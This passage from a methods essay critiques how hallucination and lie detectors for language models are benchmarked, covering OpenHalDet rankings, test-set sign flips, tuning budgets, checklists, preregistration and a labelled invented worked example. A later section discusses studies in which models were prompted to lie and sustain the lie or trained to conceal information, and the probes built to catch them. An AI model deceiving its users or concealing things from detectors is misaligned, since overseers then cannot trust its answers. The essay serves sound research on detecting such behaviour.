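The benchmark also shows whether a ranking holds on other models. The table gives the places of eight detectors among 17 entries, ranked by average AUROC over 17 datasets. (SelfCheckGPT counts twice because the benchmark includes two versions.)

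| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MIND | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| PRISM | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Self-evaluation | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version) | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| CCS | 17 | 17 | 12 | 13 |

Three of the detectors trained on hallucination labels stay in the top five throughout, but the best label-free detector is SelfCheckGPT on Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on the larger Llama, and self-evaluation on both Qwen models. A paper with SelfCheckGPT as its only baseline would therefore compare its method with a strong detector on Llama-3.2-3B and a weak one on Qwen.

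Across all 17 entries, the rank correlation between two models ranges from 0.63 to 0.95 and is highest for the two Qwen models. The on-device audit's correlation of −0.80 came from four detectors on one dataset, so averaging over many datasets seems to make rankings much steadier.

OpenHalDet used its own versions of the detectors and mostly gave each one fixed settings. HaloScope got the most tuning. Its code tried up to 15 projection sizes in both directions, then 17 thresholds, and chose among them using the training labels. HaloScope still came last on both Qwen models. Sean Du and Sharon Li co-wrote OpenHalDet and also developed HaloScope, so this result is some evidence that the team did not favour its own work.

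A shared version of a baseline can still be weak. Semantic entropy ranks between 13th and 16th in OpenHalDet, although it was the best of six detectors that Janiak and colleagues scored against a judge's labels. Li and colleagues replaced the model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, because the usual one would not run on their system. This may explain the lower ranking, but the two studies also used different tasks and models. OpenHalDet has no answer-length baseline and no separate judge model, so a paper that takes all its baselines from it will lack both.

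### Errors that every user inherits

None of the more than 1,100 AUROCs in OpenHalDet's main results is below 0.5. In *PARALLAX*, which kept its baselines' signs, 20 of 84 baseline results were below 0.5. The difference arises because OpenHalDet, as it reports in an appendix on confidence intervals, sets the direction of each score on the full test set. This scoring step uses the test labels, even though the detectors have no access to them, so the tables report results after an oracle flip.

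This rule treats all the detectors alike, but it hides the cases in which a label-free detector would have misled its users. It also inflates scores on small tests. The HumanEval test for Llama-3.2-3B has 33 items, and the published scores are consistent with a split of 10 and 23. With that split, a useless detector's score would have a standard error of 0.11, and its reported score would average about 0.59. Perplexity scored 0.53 on this test, below that average. Authors who copy such figures into a table beside their own method's native score are comparing two different quantities.

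The tables also contain signs of ordinary mistakes. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the token probabilities of the fresh answers are missing, the code for length-normalised entropy uses those of the original answer, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. That probably happened here, so anyone who cites these 13 scores as length-normalised entropy is probably citing perplexity. HaloScope's scores on the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places on nine datasets. Different models give different answers, so a copying error is the most likely explanation.

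First place on Qwen3-8B also depends on one dataset, HotpotQA, whose test set appears to be very small. Every HotpotQA score for that model is a multiple of 1/128, as would happen if each of 8 hallucinations were compared with each of 8 correct answers, making 64 pairs, and a few pairs tied. SAPLMA scored 0.953 on HotpotQA and MIND scored 0.578. SAPLMA leads on average, 0.757 to 0.742, but without HotpotQA, MIND would lead, 0.752 to 0.745.

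Because the code is public, outsiders can find such faults and fix them once for everyone. Until they do, a fault in a shared benchmark affects every paper that relies on it.

Two older projects deal with signs and tuning differently. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty methods for language models, uses a measure called the prediction rejection ratio. It compares the gain in answer quality from discarding the most uncertain answers with the largest gain possible. Random discarding scores 0, so readers can spot a method that ranks answers the wrong way by its negative score. OpenOOD, which covers detectors of unusual images, fixes each score's direction in advance in its code. Since 2023 it has also tuned settings on unusual images that it keeps out of the test. This is fairer than tuning on the test, but it assumes that users also have examples of unusual images.

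### What checklists change

Reporting rules work by making omissions visible. In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) published a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines had agreed on. In one item, they ask authors to justify their baselines. They say that authors need to describe how they trained and optimised the baselines, and warn that a baseline chosen by a different procedure from the new model may be weak. Other items cover tuning and uncertainty, but no item deals specifically with the sign of a score.

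The checklist is for scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in their own fields. It excludes research on new methods, which includes most detector papers, although Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of it could be useful for such research too.

The best evidence that checklists change behaviour comes from NeurIPS. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Pineau and colleagues, which found that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require these materials, and the share rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Sharing code also doesn't strengthen a weak baseline, though it makes the weakness easier to discover.

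Promises are less reliable than materials that authors hand over at publication. In another study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, authors promised in 1,792 biomedical papers to share data on request, and 93% of them did not. Checking the materials that authors do provide takes a lot of work. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven.

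A paper can also satisfy a checklist with a poor justification. Li and colleagues disclosed their sign rule, as a checklist would require, but a reader who looked only at the main tables would miss it. A more useful reporting rule would require specific numbers in the results table, such as the native AUROC and the number of settings tried for each method.

### Predictions registered before the run

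Medical researchers publicly register a clinical trial before it starts and name the main outcome they will measure. They can still choose a weak comparator, but readers can see if they later switch to a more flattering outcome.

Clinical trial results became less favourable after registration spread. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials on cardiovascular disease. It found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other things changed over the same period, including ordinary treatment, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

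Mittal and Mittal tried something similar in their on-device audit. They report registering two predictions before the run but do not link to a registry where readers could check the wording or the date. They have not tested the second prediction, which requires relabelling the answers.

The first prediction was that word overlap, the baseline that needs little compute, would score inside the 95% confidence interval of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT on at least half of the models, that is, at least one of the two. It did so on both, but the prediction was very easy to satisfy. On Llama, the two intervals together ran from 0.499 to 0.883, so word overlap could have scored at chance and still passed. Smaller tests have wider intervals, so they make this prediction easier to confirm even though they provide weaker evidence.

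A prediction that is harder to meet would be that word overlap scores at most 0.03 below the better of the two rivals, with the whole confidence interval for the difference above −0.03. It could fail because the baseline is worse or because the test is too small, and both are worth knowing. For a paper with a new detector, it is most useful to register the baselines, the direction of each score and the number of tuning trials.

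### Auditors with a detector of their own

Several of the papers that criticise failure detection also introduce a detector, so their authors have something to gain from weak baselines.

*PARALLAX* reports that its new detector, DRIFT, did no better than SAPLMA. The study also tested a simpler version of DRIFT that joins the activations of several layers but omits DRIFT's main idea, computing the differences between them. The simpler version did better than DRIFT on TruthfulQA with all 12 models, averaging 0.718 against 0.669. Publishing a result that undercuts one's own idea is good evidence of fairness. The researchers also fixed the probes' settings before opening the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench.

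They were less careful in describing the results. They reversed the sign of one of their own scores but not HalluShift's. They also recommended another of their methods, which needs no labels, as "the practical choice when no annotations are available", based on an AUROC of 0.571 on RAGTruth, where they reported that no method was significantly better than chance.

Cooney and colleagues took stronger precautions. They tuned their detectors on 3,000 examples whose questions and prompts did not appear among the roughly 5,000 test examples. Half of the prompts that told models to lie also told them to keep up the lie when challenged, which made the test harder for detectors that ask a follow-up question, including the team's own "Did you lie?" probe. That probe came second to a judge on the models trained to conceal something. The team concluded that no current detector can support confident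 claims about what a model believes.

The probe from Cooney and colleagues has since become a baseline itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare its published figure of 0.75 with their own probe's median AUROC of 0.94. Copying the figure saves work, but the comparison is fair only if both probes were tested on the same models and answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also built several of their own tests. In one, a judge rated a censored model's answers about politics from 0 to 100 for deception, and they kept only those rated above 90 or below 10. Leaving out the ambiguous answers gives cleaner labels but probably raises every detector's score above what it would be in use.

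Von Klinski and colleagues' probe won most clearly, but its training data included examples much like those in two of the three confound tests. An audit can still be useful when the auditors have an interest in the outcome. Its most convincing findings are those that go against the auditors' own detector, and someone else needs to rerun the comparisons that detector wins.

People who build datasets have a similar interest. Chen and colleagues list seven properties a good hallucination benchmark should have, including natural errors, human labels and long source documents. They compare 23 existing benchmarks with their own TRIVIA+, and only TRIVIA+ has all seven. The properties are sensible, but none concerns how researchers select the questions. To find more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept questions for TRIVIA+ on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. The dataset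 therefore overrepresents answers worded differently from the reference, whether they are true or false.

### A protocol and a worked example

The evidence supports five rules for a paper that proposes a detector:

1. Choose every score's sign on labelled items outside the test set.
2. Report the native score as well as the corrected one.
3. Give each method the same tuning budget, and state it.
4. Include a trivial baseline and the strongest method that could use the same labels and access.
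5. Give a confidence interval for each score and for the new method's lead.

An invented paper tests a new label-free hallucination detector on 250 hallucinations and 250 correct answers. Its authors try 20 settings of their own detector on the test set, report the best, and run three baselines once each. Someone then repeats the comparison under the five rules. For the "without labels" column, they use each method's native sign and published settings. For the next column, they try 20 settings of each adjustable method on the same 100 labelled answers from outside the test set, and also train the probe on those answers.

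| Detector | In the paper | Without labels | With 100 labels | 95% interval with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Activation spread | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Answer length | Not run | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.69 |
| Probe | Not run | Cannot run | 0.78 | 0.74–0.82 |

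Activation spread is still useless to users without labels. The new detector still ranks first for them, but its lead over semantic entropy falls from 0.08 to 0.03. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the smaller lead is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

With 100 labels, the new detector drops to third. It trails activation spread by 0.02, which could easily be chance, and the probe by 0.07, which is too large to be chance. The paper could still claim that its detector is probably the best choice for people with no labels, but it could not recommend the detector to anyone willing to check 100 answers.

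The repeat takes 80 tuning runs, 20 for each of the four methods with adjustable settings. AI coding agents could do much of this work, but running the released code does not ensure that a baseline is reliable. An agent that only ran the Apollo probe's code would have reproduced the published 96% detection rate and the threshold error behind it. To catch the error, the agent would have had to compare the code with the method described in the paper, as Cooney and colleagues did.
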